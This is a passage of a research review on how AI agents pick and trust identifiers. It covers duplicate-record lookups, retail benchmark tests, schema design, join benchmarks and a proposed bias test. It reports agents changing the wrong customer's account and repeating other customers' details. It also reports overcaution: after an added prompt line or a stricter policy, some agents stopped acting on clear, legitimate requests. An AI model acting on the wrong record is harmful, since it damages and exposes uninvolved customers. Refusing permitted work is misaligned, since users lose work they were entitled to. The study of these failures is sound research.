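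Yet agents did check some claims. In another set of tasks, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder and said the folder was empty, but the record showed one item. The 27 agents that acted reliably on true claims acted less often when a count contradicted the user (28% of runs) than when the user made no claim (67%). The result was almost the same when the record listed the item instead of giving a count. The earlier agents may check what a user says about the record they are about to change, but trust what the user says about other records. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two sets of tasks also differ in domain and wording.

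### Why a better model cannot find a hidden duplicate

When the search returns one of two reservations with no sign of the other, the agent has little reason to hesitate. The tool's description also didn't mention the limit, so an agent that relied on it would treat the result as a complete list. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better in this position unless it asks the user.

The proof compares two worlds, one with a single Sophia Silva and one with two. The worlds are indistinguishable if every lookup the agent may make returns results with the same probabilities in both, whatever has happened so far. Write π for the agent's policy, meaning the rule by which it picks each next step from what it has seen, and α(π) for the probability that it acts before asking the user anything. Then

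α₁(π) = α₂(π)

where the subscripts give the number of matching reservations. The reasoning goes step by step. The agent starts from the same request in both worlds, so it makes each possible first lookup with the same probability. The result has the same probabilities too, so the agent again has the same information when it chooses its second step, and so on until it acts or asks. A more capable model has a different π, but the equation holds for every π.

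In an invented example, an agent receives 1,000 cancellation requests, 20 of which have a hidden duplicate, and the search returns the wrong reservation for half of those 20. An agent that always acts cancels 10 wrong flights. One that asks the user in a random half of all cases cancels about five wrong flights and asks 500 questions, nearly all of them unnecessary. The agent can rule out wrong cancellations only by asking all 1,000 users, and only if their answers are enough to distinguish the reservations.

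Real lookups seldom make the two worlds perfectly indistinguishable. The reservation on the screen may have a route or date that looks wrong for this user, and in the experiment an agent could have guessed the other reservation's four-digit number. The proof allows for such differences by showing that if the agent's possible histories in the two worlds differ in probability by at most ε, then α₁ and α₂ also differ by at most ε. In the experiment, every earlier agent using a first-match search acted at a rate within 12.5 points of its rate with one record.

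The same reasoning applies to any safeguard that relies only on what the agent has seen, such as a warning in the prompt. It must reduce how often the agent acts by the same amount whether the name matches one record or two, so it can't prevent wrong cancellations without also blocking correct ones. The note about possible other matches had this effect on the three newest models. It cut the rate at which they acted to 3–14% when there were two records and 4–13% when there was only one.

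### One added line in the prompt

When the search does show signs of the duplicate, a warning can be selective. The researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to act "only within what [the user's] words authorize". If the description matched several records, or a record contradicted the user, the instructions were to report what it had found and ask.

The line reduced how often the earlier agents acted on a counted duplicate from 54% to 9%. It also reduced how often they acted on a single, unambiguous match, from 80% to about 45%. The effect varied between agents, and the table shows the percentage of runs in which individual agents acted.

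| Agent | One match, without the line | One match, with it | Second match counted, without the line | Second match counted, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95 | 5 | 51 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 96 | 16 | 95 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51 | 100 | 73 | 100 |

Seven of the 36 agents used the line as intended and kept acting on single matches. Another 16 acted in at most a quarter of the runs where the request was clear. Six of the seven opened the second record in at least 65% of the runs with a count, so they were checking the records, while most of the 16 had simply stopped acting. The line had the opposite of its intended effect on Llama 4 Scout.

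An explicit check before each action similarly reduced task completion in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026), which gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing the right Alex. Agents that had to act immediately always picked the right tool but chose the wrong person or object in 26% of runs, and in 20% of runs on the tasks with colliding names. When the agents could act only if one candidate was clearly the best, the wrong choices disappeared, but completion fell from 74% to 32%. Only five of the 60 tasks had no right answer, so most of the lost completions were tasks the agent could have finished. The 26% is inflated, since agents that weren't allowed to ask could only guess on those five.

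### A second customer in a retail benchmark

The flight requests were short and artificial. For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues modified *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper and changes orders in a database. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the shopper by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the shopper has already given a user ID. So an agent that searches by name here is following a human-written rule to use a readable field. The user IDs are also not very opaque, since one is `mei_davis_8935`.

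The lookup by name and zip code returns the first customer who matches. No two of the benchmark's 500 customers share both, so the original tasks could not expose this weakness. The researchers took 87 tasks in which the shopper gives a zip code but no email address, and added a second customer to each. The added customer has the same name, city and zip code as the shopper but a different street, email address and orders. For each version of the lookup, thirteen earlier agents each handled one conversation per task, 1,131 in total, with DeepSeek V3.2 playing the shopper.

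When the added customer came first in the database, the agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 23% of conversations, in most cases without first questioning whether they had the right account. They completed 10% of the tasks, compared with 65% when there was one customer. The added customer's account contained none of the orders the shopper asked about, which probably prevented many more mistakes. The missing orders would not have prevented an agent from changing the delivery address if the shopper had requested that.

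Most of the 87 shoppers knew only their name and zip code, so the agent could not have established which account was theirs by asking. The researchers therefore repeated the test with shoppers who also knew their street, and compared four lookups. A leak here means the agent told the shopper something from the other customer's record, such as an order number or full address.

| Lookup | Changes to the wrong account | Leaks | Tasks completed |
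|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, for comparison | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| First match, shopper first | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with streets partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Listing every match prevented most of the wrong changes, but agents often opened both accounts to tell them apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. The masked lookup hid digits of the house number but left the street name visible. Agents read the choices out to the shopper and named the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where this could be measured.

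The street check moves the comparison from the agent to the server:

1. The agent looks up the shopper's name and zip code.
2. If two customers match, the server returns an error asking for a street address, with no user IDs.
3. The agent asks the shopper for the street and repeats the lookup with the answer.
4. The server returns a user ID only if that street matches exactly one of the customers.

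The zeros for wrong changes and leaks follow from this design, as long as shoppers know their street and give it truthfully. The test was needed to show whether agents could still do their work, and no agent's task completion rate fell more than six percentage points below its rate with one customer. Nobody has tested the check with shoppers who lie or have forgotten an old address. A stranger who knows the street would also pass the check, so a real shop would still need a login.

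The street is also a readable field. Shoppers rarely know their database IDs, so an agent has to start with details they can provide. Checking this second readable field distinguishes the two customers, and the agent then uses the user ID for every change.

With the first-match lookup, the newer models changed the wrong account about as often as the earlier agents did, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40. Neither changed the wrong account when the lookup returned every match. For the 13 earlier agents, the added prompt line made little difference here, reducing wrong changes from 262 to 240 of 1,131 conversations.

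A stricter policy stopped the errors because it kept the models from completing most tasks. It included a note that other users might match. In that case, a name and zip code were not enough, and the shopper had to supply something like an email address. In the version with one customer, where there was no second record to cause confusion, the two newer models completed 2 of 80 tasks under this policy instead of 67.

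### How often tools hide matching records

The retail lookup is an unusually bad design. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the source code of 418 lookup tools, and it found only four that clearly return just the first of several records with the same key. Tools that return a limited list with no notice of the limit are far more common. Excluding benchmarks, they made up 40% of the sampled tools that had a limit. In most of these cases, the underlying service had reported that more records existed, but the tool dropped that information. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, though, so two Sophia Silvas would both appear. The researchers chose the sample by hand, so it can't show how common such tools are in general.

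Agents don't always fetch the rest of a long list even when they can. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found no agent requesting a second batch of results in the logs of one service that connects coding agents to other software, although this did not hold in logs from two other teams. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated office work and found that harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, had fallen from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. Some of that improvement may have come from models seeing the public tasks in training. The newer models still sometimes treated five search results as the complete calendar, although the tool's description said that a search returns at most five events.

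## Choosing keys when designing and joining tables

The agents that handled flight and shop requests had to use the keys the tools' developers had chosen. An agent that designs a database chooses the keys itself, so one that favored readable fields could make the email address the key of its customer table. Nobody appears to have counted how often models choose natural keys, integers or UUIDs for the tables they design. In the few published examples, models usually create an ID column, which suggests that the problem arises more in linking separate systems than in designing one.

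### Keys in tables that models design

In the post *Agentic Schema Design* (2025), DoltHub, the company behind the database Dolt, describes asking Claude Code for a simple database of employees and teams without mentioning keys. The agent gave each table an `id` column that numbers the rows automatically, and made it the primary key, the field that identifies each row. It also gave employees a compulsory, unique email address, which could have served as the key, but the agent didn't use it as one. When DoltHub asked for UUIDs instead of row numbers, the agent changed both keys and the two columns that refer to them.

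An agent with a strong general preference for readable fields would probably have chosen the email address. A weaker preference could have gone unnoticed, because programmers so often number their rows in a column called `id` that habit alone would produce this design. The evidence also comes from a single run in June 2025.

*On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling* (Félix, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) has similar examples. GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3 designed tables for a system that records who enters a hospital, and the published excerpts contain invented keys such as `hospital_id` and `hospital_department_id`. In one design, GPT-5.1 linked each visit to both a hospital and a department, although each department already belongs to a hospital. The database could therefore record a visit to hospital A in a department of hospital B. Every key in that excerpt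 is an ID, so this is a modeling error unrelated to readability. Félix and colleagues scored whether the keys followed a consistent pattern but did not count how many keys were of each type.

In a much larger experiment, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models design databases from 757 written descriptions (*How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*). They compared each key with the one in a reference design, and the best model's score for keys and uniqueness rules was only 0.41 out of 1 on one collection and 0.35 on the other. These low scores don't show that the models chose natural keys, because a model that writes `customer_id` where the reference has `id` is marked wrong, just as it would be for `email`. The earlier *Text2Schema* (2025) also required an exact match. The 2026 paper doesn't report how often the models chose natural keys, but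 sorting the keys in its 3,785 designs by type would show this for all the designs that parsed.

In another test, Chakrabarti and colleagues removed the keys and uniqueness rules from existing designs and asked GPT-4o-mini to restore them. It recovered 87% of those where the remaining design contained a clue, such as a telling column name, and 64% of those where it seemed to contain none. The 64% is hard to explain unless the model was following common programming practice. That fits the habit explanation, although here the habit may well be to use IDs.

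Anyone who does count keys will also have to check what instructions the agents had, because an agent that follows written rules about keys doesn't show its own preference. The *Database schema design guide*, a set of written rules for a project's database files, prescribes automatic integers as primary keys, and UUIDs where applicable. Its model table of users has an integer key and an ordinary email column.

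Models do choose readable keys when the task calls for them. *SLIDERS* (2026) describes a system that extracts records from documents and then looks for records that describe the same thing. For lines from cash flow statements, the model chose a key that combined the company's name, the end of its fiscal year and the name of the item, in all three rounds of a vote. This was sensible because numbering the records during extraction would have given two copies of the same line different numbers, so the system could not have used those numbers to find duplicates.

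These examples make a general readability bias less likely, but they don't show what an agent does when two systems share no obvious ID. MenuGen, for example, had an ID for every user, and its error arose only in matching users to Stripe's payments.

### Joining books to their reviews

The Data Agent Benchmark, introduced in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), tests this kind of link. The researchers built it after interviewing six companies about the questions they want agents to answer. It has 104 questions about 17 datasets, each spread over at least two databases. In 76 of the questions, the agent has to reconcile identifiers that differ between tables, usually because the researchers altered them.

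One dataset has a table of books and a table of reviews. The same book might be `bid_123` in the first and `bref_123` in the second. The column names differ too, since the reviews store the book's ID under `purchase_id`. Both tables also have a readable column called `title`, but in the second table it contains the title of the review. Here are some invented rows, first from the table of books:

| book_id | title |
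|---|---|
| bid_123 | The Lighthouse Keeper |
| bid_124 | Winter Bread |

And from the table of reviews:

| purchase_id | title | rating |
|---|---|---|
| bref_123 | Could not put it down | 5 |
| bref_123 | Lovely | 5 |
| bref_124 | Winter Bread | 5 |
| bref_124 | Too long | 2 |

One of the benchmark's questions asks for English-language books in the "Literature & Fiction" category with a perfect average rating of 5.0. To answer it, an agent can proceed as follows:

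1. It reads the column names and a few rows of each table.
2. It works out that `purchase_id` identifies a book, although the name suggests a sale.
3. It removes `bid_` and `bref_`, which leaves 123 or 124 on both sides.
4. It joins the tables on that number and averages the ratings of each book.
5. It finds each book's language and category in columns of text and drops the books that don't qualify.

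In the invented rows, *The Lighthouse Keeper* averages 5.0 and *Winter Bread* averages 3.5. An agent that joined on `title` would match only the third review, so it would report a perfect average for *Winter Bread* and find no reviews of *The Lighthouse Keeper*.

Ma and colleagues ran three agents five times on each of the dataset's three questions, for 15 attempts per agent. They repeated this without the hints, which explain how the IDs match, and again without the description of the tables. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 15.

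| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and hints | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Description only | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 11 | 15 | 15 |

Even with no help, the agents were right in 41 of 45 attempts. Joining on titles was very unlikely to produce that result, so they must nearly always have found the link between the IDs. This is the best available evidence that current agents will use an opaque identifier when a readable column with the same name in both tables is the wrong choice.

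However, the title was such a poor key that an agent that tried it would get almost no matches and would probably look for something else, whatever its preference. With an email address that matches 90% of payments, the agent would see no such sign of a problem. A mild readability bias could therefore go undetected in this test and still cause errors in a shop.

### What went wrong in the other questions

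The benchmark as a whole was much harder. GPT-5.5 had the best average at 57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 48%. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 196 failed attempts. It attributed 57% of them to a faulty implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to the wrong choice of data. One author checked 30 of the attempts and agreed exactly with GPT-5 on 20.

None of these categories is specific to the choice of key. Joining on a name could count as choosing the wrong column or as a faulty implementation, which includes invalid joins. We therefore don't know how many agents fell back on names or titles, though someone could count them in the records of all attempts, which the researchers published. The researchers describe four failures on the book questions in detail, and none involved a join on titles. One agent averaged the books' averages instead of the individual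 ratings, another left out the condition that the rating be 5.0, a third looked at only 200 reviews, and a fourth searched for the language in the wrong columns.

The hints made little difference overall. Without them, average scores rose by two points for Claude and one for GPT-5.5, and fell by four for Gemini. In one case, a hint warning of altered IDs led an agent to discard the right answer, even though the altered IDs did not affect that question. Without the hint, the agent got the question right in two of five attempts.

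A dataset of government contracts shows what happens when the opaque identifier itself is unreliable. The researchers replaced some characters in the award IDs with similar ones, such as 0 with O or 5 with S, separately in each table. The chance was about one in ten per character. If an ID contains five characters of this kind, both copies survive unchanged with a probability of

0.9^5 × 0.9^5 = 0.35

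so an exact join would miss about two thirds of such awards. Ma and colleagues report that without the hints the agents never discovered the alterations, made far fewer tool calls and answered wrongly. Yet only GPT-5.5 scored lower on this dataset without hints (38% instead of 50%), while Claude and Gemini scored slightly higher. The agents may have failed to notice the problem, but noticing it evidently didn't help two of them much.

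In a dataset about music sales, agents may have trusted IDs too much. To answer the dataset's questions, an agent has to work out which records describe the same song. If it treated each ID as a different song, it would miss some of a song's revenue. Without hints, GPT-5.5's score fell from 67% to 27% and Gemini's from 73% to 27%. It isn't clear from the published analysis whether this mistake caused the drop. If it did, the error was the opposite of readability bias.

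A project-management software company that Ma and colleagues interviewed joins its own customer and user tables on customer ID. But its customer records share only the company name with its accounts in the sales system Salesforce, so its analysts have to join those on the name, after converting it to lower case and removing endings such as "Inc". They need a looser comparison to match "IBM" with "International Business Machines".

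### A benchmark that favors descriptive names

De, Wang and Gupta (2026) built a preference for readable fields into *TABJOINBENCH*, a benchmark for methods that find joinable tables. A method receives one column of a table and has to find matching columns among thousands of other tables. For one of the benchmark's three parts, they had GPT-4o split each of several datasets published by New York City into two tables with exactly one column in common, and used that column as the correct answer.

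GPT-4o was prompted not to invent surrogate keys. If a descriptive name and a code identified the same thing, it was supposed to put the name in both tables. It could share the code only if there was no such name. For example, if a dataset lists schools with a code, a name, an address and the number of pupils, GPT-4o should put the name in both tables and the code in only one. The code then can't be the right answer, because the second table doesn't contain it.

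The later checks reinforced the preference. One author reviewed 82 of the splits by hand and kept 70, following a guideline that was also to prefer descriptive text to codes. In the part of the benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, De and colleagues removed every column whose values all had the same length, which would include any column of UUIDs, because such columns usually contain codes.

The third part consists of joins from existing database queries, most of them on numeric IDs. The table shows how often the first column each method returned was a correct match. LSH Ensemble compares column values, and DeepJoin uses a language model trained for this task.

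| Part of the benchmark | Usual shared column | LSH Ensemble | DeepJoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia tables | Names of people, places and organizations | 97% | 88% |
| New York City data | A descriptive name where there is one | 94% | 95% |
| Database queries | A numeric ID | 16% | 59% |

These scores don't measure preference, because the methods are given the column to match and never choose between a name and an ID. De and colleagues also didn't test any agents. The scores do suggest that columns of numeric IDs are harder to match, and De and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Row numbers such as 1 to 500 occur in many unrelated tables, so shared values are weak evidence that two columns match. Random UUIDs avoid this problem because they almost never match by chance. The benchmark also deliberately renumbers some ID columns, so comparing values is useless there.

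If someone used the New York data to test how agents choose keys, an agent with a strong readability bias would score well, because the data was built with the descriptive name as the right answer, even where a programmer would have used the code.

*Hybrid Querying Over Relational Databases and Large Language Models* (2024) offers a precedent for this choice, with a better justification. It replaced integer keys with a combination of each superhero's name and real name so that a model could supply missing facts, such as the hero's publisher, from its own knowledge. A model can't tell from a number which hero it refers to, so that task required a readable key, but a join doesn't.

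Other research tools have the opposite preference. The prompt in *LLM-FK* (2026), a system for finding links between tables, tells the model to prefer column names that contain "id", "key" or "code". *DBAutoDoc* (2026), which documents old databases, scores possible keys with a formula:

score = 50 × uniqueness + 20 × name + 15 × data type + 15 × pattern

A column scores 100 if its name looks like a key's, and 20 more if it also contains unique values of a suitable type. A unique, automatically numbered `customer_id` in a customer table would score 120. A unique `email` column gets 50 points for uniqueness, 9 for being text and at most 10 for its pattern, but the formula then halves the total because the name is unusual for a key. That leaves at most about 35, well below the 70 needed for acceptance. A model working inside either system would seem to favor IDs, regardless of what it would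 choose on its own.

### Two codes for the same customer

Readability can't explain every wrong choice of key. *Scalable Join Inference for Large Context Graphs* (Tripathi, Shetye and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that works out how a company's tables fit together by combining column statistics with a language model's judgment. In a test on TPC-DS, a standard artificial database about a retailer, the customer table had two columns that looked like keys. The system chose `C_CUSTOMER_ID` instead of the actual primary key, `C_CUSTOMER_SK`, where SK stands for surrogate key.

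Both columns contain codes that tell a reader nothing about the customer. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the error to their similar properties, and the scoring rule that they publish suggests a more specific cause. It adds up points for how closely the column's name matches the table's name, how many of its values are distinct, and whether its name ends like that of a key:

| Column | Matches the table's name | Distinct values | Typical ending | Total |
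|---|---|---|---|---|
| `C_CUSTOMER_ID` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `C_CUSTOMER_SK` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that every value in both columns is distinct. The wrong column is chosen because the rule recognizes endings such as "id", "key" and "nr" but not "sk". The mistake may therefore come from a rule that people wrote rather than from the language model.

The same weakness probably affected other tables, since TPC-DS uses the ending "sk" throughout. The system identified primary keys with 29% accuracy on TPC-DS, compared with 96% on a real customer's database. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to unusual names and to multi-column keys, which the system can't detect. A preference for readable fields would have led to a different error in the customer table, such as choosing the email address.

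## How to test an agent for the bias

A single task in *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on security training for coding agents, appears to be the closest anyone has come to measuring readability bias directly. The task comes from Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. When someone signs in through a company's login system with an email address that already has a Sentry account, Sentry asks whether to link that login to the account. The flawed code checked only that the address belonged to a real account, so an attacker who could make a login system report the victim's address as the attacker's own could confirm the link and take over the account.

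A safe version links a login to an account only if the person confirming the link is already logged in to that account. All four solutions that *AuraForge* describes required the person to be logged in, but they accepted any account and then linked the login to the account that matched the email address.

The resulting code trusts email addresses much as apps with the nOAuth flaw do. But Sentry's existing code had already found the account by its address, so the solutions didn't involve choosing a key. They left out a comparison with the logged-in user, which looks more like a gap in skill than a preference for readable fields. There was also no matching task in which trusting an opaque field would have been the mistake.

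### Four fields in six pairs

A proper test could use small coding tasks like this invented one. A language school's students log in to its website and buy lesson credits. The agent must write code that adds the credits to a student's balance after a payment. The prompt doesn't mention identifiers, matching or email addresses. The payment records and the school's student table both contain the same two of the following four fields.

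| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the login, permanent | Username (`ana-silva`) | Student ID (`u-8Kq2`) |
| Supplied at checkout, can change | Email address | Device ID (`d-5Rw9`) |

The username and the student ID always lead to the right student. The email address fails when a student pays from another address, and the device ID fails when a student buys a new phone. Both should fail equally often, say for 10 students in 100. The four fields make six pairs:

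| Fields offered | Fit for the job | What the choice measures |
|---|---|---|
| Email address, student ID | Student ID | Choosing the readable field when it is wrong |
| Username, device ID | Username | Choosing the readable field when it is right |
| Username, student ID | Both | Preference when neither choice is a mistake |
| Email address, device ID | Neither | Preference when both choices are equally bad |
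| Email address, username | Username | Mistakes when both fields are readable |
| Device ID, student ID | Student ID | Mistakes when both fields are opaque |

The last two pairs help explain mistakes in the others. Suppose an agent chooses the email address over the student ID in 30% of runs. If it also chooses the email address over the username in 30% of runs, readability can't be the reason, because both fields are readable. The agent may not have considered that addresses change, or it may be following habit. If it chooses the email address over the username in only 10% of runs, something about the student ID is making the agent less likely to choose it.

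*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement to test whether models know when to act. Models were asked whether it was wise to use a humidifier or a dehumidifier, with each device paired with both a room that was too dry and one that was too wet. Each device was right in one room and wrong in the other, so a model could not do well just by favoring one device.

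The test should use several stories, because one about a school's students might prompt the agent to choose email addresses by association. Other templates could match library loans to borrowers or repairs to bicycles. Some should use fields with no precedent in human code, to distinguish a preference for readable fields from a habit learned from that code. For example, plots in a community garden could have both painted names such as Blue Gate and codes such as `p-7Kx2`, either of which would work for matching harvests to plots.

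*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) is a good model for wording the prompts. Ong and Vikati sent Claude Code 2,430 requests such as "add user authentication", without naming any product, and recorded which product it chose. They phrased each request in five ways, ran each phrasing three times per model and project, and restored the project's files after every run. On average, the same product was the top choice across phrasings 76% of the time, so a tester who used only one phrasing could mistake an effect of the wording for a preference.

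### Name, form, position and availability

A column called `email` differs from one called `student_id` in more than readability. The experimenter therefore has to vary the other differences separately.

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Column name | Accurate (`student_id`), uninformative (`ref_7`) or misleading |
| Form of the opaque values | Short number, short random code, ID with its creation time, random UUID |
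| Position | Readable field first or opaque field first |
| Availability | Both systems hold the field, or the agent has to pass it on |

Names need separate treatment because models often follow a misleading name even when the code contradicts it. Position matters because programmers usually put a table's key in the first column. *DBAutoDoc* uses this convention to identify primary keys, and on one sample database, its rules about column position raised the share of proposed keys that were correct from 47.9% to 95.7%. An agent may have learned the same convention, so it might choose the student ID for its position if that field always came first.

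Varying whether the student ID is available helps show whether an agent prefers the email address or just has no alternative. In the easier setting, both systems already hold the ID, while in the harder one, the payment record contains it only if the agent fills in an empty reference field like Stripe's. An agent that uses the ID in the easier setting but the email address in the harder one is probably avoiding extra work or failing to notice that it could add the ID. Some runs could offer no way to pass the ID on, but using the email address in those runs isn't a mistake, so the bias calculation should exclude them.

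These settings make 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations for each pair of fields that includes an opaque one. The experimenter can estimate each feature's average effect without running every combination many times, by drawing the settings at random for each run, with every setting equally common.

The prompt should also come in three versions: one with no hint, one that mentions that students sometimes pay from a parent's address, and one that states that the credits must go to the student who was logged in. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) argues that, for many security properties, models can write the safe version of a program once told it is required. An agent that fails even with the explicit rule lacks the skill. An agent that succeeds with the hint but not without it had overlooked the problem, while one that succeeds only with the rule is more likely to be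 acting from preference or habit.

### Scoring the code by changing the data

A safer way to score a run is to run the app, change the data and see who gets the credits. Searching the finished code for the word "email" is simpler, but an app may use the address only to send a receipt. In the table, Ana is logged in and buys credits four times, and Ben is another student. Each column shows the result for a different way of matching.

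| Ana's payment | Email only | Email first, then ID | ID first, then email | ID only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual address | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| An address no student has | Nobody | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ben's address | Ben | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| Her usual address, no ID in the record | Ana | Ana | Ana | Nobody |

Each method produces a different set of results, so four purchases are enough to identify which one the agent used. Designs that use both fields are common enough to matter. DX, whose software links people to their use of Claude Code, looks for a matching account or user ID first and falls back on the email address only if the two records don't have conflicting IDs. The test should count this as choosing the ID, because the address matters only when there is no ID to compare. A design that tries the address first should count as choosing the address, even though it credits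 Ana correctly when nobody has the address she typed.

To detect matching by name, the experimenter adds a second Ana Silva, as Zhao and colleagues did with their retail customers. The namesake should come before Ana in the database in some runs and after her in others, to catch lookups that return only the first match. To detect matching by device, the experimenter has Ana pay from a new phone.

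Every set of checks needs an ordinary purchase that must succeed. Otherwise, an app that never credits anyone would pass every check for wrong credits. *AuraForge* included a similar check in its Sentry task, where the rightful owner had to be able to link an account. The test should separately count code that doesn't run, payments that reach nobody, and payments that reach the wrong student.

Ong and Vikati's *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026) shows that this kind of scoring works for security. They asked two agents to build the same web app without specifying the security settings, then ran 33 automated attacks on the results. In their earlier survey of product choices, they had used other Claude Code agents to read the responses and extract each choice. Those agents could identify a choice in only 85% of responses, and Ong and Vikati list the possible bias of a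 model judging its own output as a limitation.

Some agents will ask a question instead of choosing. In the product survey, Claude Code asked for clarification in 136 of the 357 responses without an identifiable choice. The experimenter should record such questions separately, because asking "Can students pay from a different address?" is arguably the best possible response to the school's request. A scripted reply such as "use your judgment" would let the run continue without revealing the answer.

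### Separating bias from skill

Suppose the test gives the following invented rates. "Readable right" is the choice between a username and a device ID, where the username is correct. "Readable wrong" is the choice between an email address and a student ID, where the student ID is correct.

| Agent | Chooses readable when right | Chooses readable when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 82.5% |
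| B | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| C | 70% | 5% | 82.5% |

Accuracy is the average share of correct choices, so for agent A it is (95 + 70) / 2. A and C have the same accuracy, and B's is slightly higher. But A usually errs by choosing the readable field, C usually errs by choosing the opaque one, and B makes both errors equally often. In a workload where the readable field is wrong in 80% of tasks, A would make mistakes in 25% of all tasks, B in 15% and C in 10%.

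Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two parts of this behavior. Imagine that each task gives the agent some amount of evidence, x, for the readable field. The amounts vary from task to task along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a spread of 1. When the readable field is right, the curve is centered on d′/2, and when it is wrong, on −d′/2. The agent chooses the readable field whenever x exceeds a threshold c. If H is how often it chooses that field when it is right and F how often it does so when it is wrong, then

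H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal curve below v. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.95) = 1.645 because 95% of the curve lies below 1.645. Applying z to both lines gives

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second from the first gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the response bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For agent A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.30) is −0.524. Its sensitivity is 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17, and its bias is −½ (1.645 − 0.524) = −0.56. For B, the two values are 1.036 and −1.036, which gives a sensitivity of 2.07 and a bias of 0. C has the same sensitivity as A but a bias of +0.56. A negative bias means that the agent needs less evidence to choose the readable field. A and B are almost equally good at telling the two kinds of task apart, and they differ mainly in which field they favor when unsure.

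Real models show the same pattern in other decisions. On a benchmark about when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

If an agent chooses the readable field in every run of one kind, z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses a standard correction that adds half a choice to each count and one run to each total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

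The main weakness of c is that its zero point depends on the tasks. Suppose agents easily foresee that a device ID will change, but few think of a student paying from a parent's address. An agent with no preference for readable fields could then produce A's 95% and 30%, and c would wrongly indicate a bias. Dong and colleagues point out that any test that only labels answers right or wrong has this problem. Making both unfit fields fail equally often helps, but one failure may still be easier to foresee than the other. The comparison with the username is a better safeguard, because the email address is just as unfit there and only the alternative changes.

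Dong and colleagues' own solution was to grade the evidence. Adapted to keys, x becomes the share of payments that the readable field matches correctly minus the share that the opaque field does, and the experimenter fits

P(readable) = σ(a(x − τ))

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, a is its steepness and τ is the value of x at which the agent chooses each field half the time. If τ were −0.06, the agent would be treating the two fields as equal when the readable one matched six fewer payments in a hundred, which is an easier number to interpret than c = −0.56. This version requires sample data in which the agent can see the failures, so it gives away part of the answer. It may also produce no smooth curve. Dong and colleagues' models mostly responded to whether an action would help, not to how much.

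The bias also depends on both the agent and its instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt and measured how readily they refused requests. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and every model shifted in the same direction. Sensitivity changed by smaller amounts and less consistently. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise concludes that the threshold is a property of the model together with the prompt. An experimenter should therefore publish the full system prompt and repeat the test with at least one other prompt.

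### How many runs the test needs

The standard error of a rate p measured in n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. To measure a rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points, the test needs

n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

Repeated runs of the same template are not independent, though. If the library template happens to suggest email addresses, it will do so in all of its runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such groups made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large. With m runs of each template and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of runs has to be divided by

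1 + ρ(m − 1)

For 20 templates with 16 runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4. The 320 runs are therefore worth only 80 independent ones, and the margin is 10 points instead of 5. Even unlimited repeats of 20 templates would never be worth more than 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent runs. It is much better to write more templates:

| Templates × runs of each | Margin if ρ = 0.2 | Margin if ρ = 0.5 |
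|---|---|---|
| 20 × 16 | ±10.0 points | ±14.6 points |
| 80 × 4 | ±6.4 points | ±7.9 points |
| 320 × 1 | ±5.0 points | ±5.0 points |

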